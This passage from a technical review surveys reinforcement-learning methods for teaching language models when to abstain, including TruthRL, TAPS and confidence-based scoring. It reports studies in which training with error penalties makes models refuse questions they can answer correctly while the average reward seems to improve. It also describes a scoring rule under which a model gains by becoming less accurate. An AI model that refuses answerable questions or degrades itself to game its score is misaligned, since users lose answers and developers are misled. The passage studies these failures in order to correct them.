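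Gao and colleagues tested group size directly. With four replies per question instead of eight, Llama's correct answers fell from 42.7 to 32.2 percent and its refusals rose from 40.6 to 56.8 percent. They attribute the drop to solvable questions that were marked as unsolvable because the group was smaller. This fits the calculation, in which the break-even point for a model that nearly always answers rises to about 0.33 with groups of four. Groups of 16 did no better than groups of eight, at 41.8 percent correct, so noise from group size seems to matter less beyond eight replies. However, smaller groups also make every other part of training noisier.

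### Why error penalties can silence a model

In August 2026, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, gave a more general explanation of such collapses. Let *a* be the probability that the model attempts a question and *v* the log-odds of an attempt. For one question, the gradient with respect to *v* is

*a*(1 − *a*) × [(1 + *c*)*p* − *c* − β(*v* − *v*₀)],

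where *v*₀ is the starting value of *v* and β sets how strongly training pulls the model back towards its starting point. The first part of the bracket is the expected score of answering, and the last part is the pull.

If each question had its own *v*, nearly all of them would settle on the right side of the break-even point. But questions in a network share parameters, so when answering everything would lose points on average, the hard questions lower *v* for the easy ones too. As *a* approaches 0, so does the factor *a*(1 − *a*), which multiplies both the reward and the pull, so neither can quickly bring the answers back. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero, so a developer watching it would see steady improvement.

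Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, another set of factual questions. The model had to start with one of two tokens, one for answering and one for refusing, so they could read the probability of an attempt directly. In all three training runs, the median probability of an attempt on 500 held-out questions that the model answered well fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model still got 94 to 97 percent of these questions right.

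This is the clearest demonstration of spurious refusals in any of the reinforcement learning studies, and it involved no mislabelled questions. In a control run, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else. The median stayed at 1.000, which indicates that the hard questions had caused the loss of the easy ones.

In a single run with a 7B model, the collapse lasted about 6,000 steps before the model began answering again. By the end, the median probability was 1.0 but the mean was 0.65, so the model still refused many easy questions some or all of the time.

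Che and colleagues built their training mixture so that answering everything would lose points, a condition real data may not meet. When given documents, Llama got slightly more CRAG questions right than wrong before training, which may be why TruthRL stayed stable there. In Gao and colleagues' set-up, Llama got 38.7 percent of Natural Questions right and 55.3 percent wrong, and training collapsed. Che and colleagues also haven't tested freely worded refusals, where no single token determines whether the model answers.

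Group normalization causes a separate problem when attempts are rare. A group of eight then contains at most one attempt, and after normalization that attempt's advantage is √7 if it is correct and −√7 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty *c*. The model therefore breaks even at a 0.5 chance of being correct. A developer who sets *c* = 4.5, intending the model to answer only when that chance is above 0.82, would train it to answer even when the chance is 0.6.

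Their repair is to stop training abstention as a choice. The model answers every question and reports a confidence *r*, and the developer withholds low-confidence answers only after training. The score for each answer is

α*Y* + 1 − (*Y* − *r*)²,

where *Y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On average, the best report is *r* = *p*. The first term is needed because accurate confidence alone can reward ignorance. With α = 0, an honest report earns 0.79 points on average at *p* = 0.3 but 0.91 at *p* = 0.1, so the model gains by getting worse. With α = 2, the value Che and colleagues used, the scores are 1.39 and 1.11.

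With this score, the share of the 1.5B model's answers shown on the basis of its confidence rose from 47 percent to between 78 and 81 percent, on questions that it usually gets right. The researchers attribute the answers still hidden, about a fifth, to the simple linear layer that reads confidence from the model's activations. For the 7B model, the share shown was 98 percent. The researchers did not test confidence that the model states in words.

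### Abstention without abstention training

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also move the decision to abstain outside the model in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (October 2026). Their method, TAPS, first trains the model with GRPO for correct answers only, then fits a separate confidence estimator and withholds any answer that scores below a threshold. Their best estimator overall is a probe of the model's last-layer activations.

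They compared methods at equal coverage (the share of questions answered) by setting the TAPS threshold to match each trained model's coverage. They then compared the share of answers that were wrong. The tests covered Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. At equal coverage, fewer errors mean more correct answers, so their results convert into correct answers per 100 questions. The table shows averages over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

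| Method compared | Questions answered | Correct with that method | Correct with untrained model and probe | Correct with TAPS and probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 42.7 | 31.0 | 33.4 | 35.0 |
| TruthRL | 55.8 | 42.2 | 39.5 | 42.4 |

In the version of R-Tuning tested, the model gives an answer and then states whether it is sure, and "unsure" counts as an abstention. This did worse than leaving the model untrained and adding a probe. TruthRL and TAPS performed almost equally. Zhang and colleagues report that TAPS had fewer errors than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, which include three settings of TruthRL's abstention reward. The advantage came from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model; on the other two models, TAPS had slightly more errors on average.

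They also found that, on average, 84 percent of TruthRL's abstentions were on questions that the starting model had answered wrongly. About one in six therefore replaced a correct answer, though some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. Withholding the starting model's answers when ten sampled answers disagreed too much in meaning (high semantic entropy) gave nearly the same figure, 85 percent. TruthRL's advantage over this method came from learning to answer better, which training for correctness alone also achieves.

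TAPS therefore isn't much more accurate than TruthRL at choosing which answers to withhold, but it makes the lost correct answers easier to recover. If TAPS withholds too many correct answers, a developer can lower the threshold to restore withheld answers without retraining.

TruthRL offers much less control. Zhang and colleagues retrained it with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which should put the break-even point at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, but coverage varied by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings. In a further test with Qwen2.5-7B, a reward of −1 led the model to answer almost everything, while −0.9 cut coverage sharply. At −0.9, answering should still have had a higher expected reward than abstaining for any question with *p* above 0.05. Normalization probably explains much of this. In a group with only abstentions and wrong answers, any abstention reward above −1 produces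 the same advantages, so the developer's choice of reward has no effect in the groups from which the model learns to abstain. Wei and colleagues had more success on CRAG with documents, where the same three rewards produced abstention rates of 15, 24 and 34 percent.

Refusal rates also differ greatly between studies of the same method. Zhang and colleagues' TruthRL version of Qwen2.5-7B declined about half of Natural Questions, while Gao and colleagues' version declined 83 percent. The two teams used different prompts, group sizes and lengths of training, and Zhang and colleagues excluded questions for which any method produced an invalid reply. A developer can't predict from the rewards alone how many questions a model will stop answering after TruthRL training.

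TAPS still depends on graded answers, so its probe can learn a grader's mistakes. The developer also has to refit the probe after the model changes, since training for correctness often weakened Llama's own confidence signals. But grading mistakes affect only an answer's score, and a developer can correct them by regrading the answers and refitting the probe, without retraining the model.
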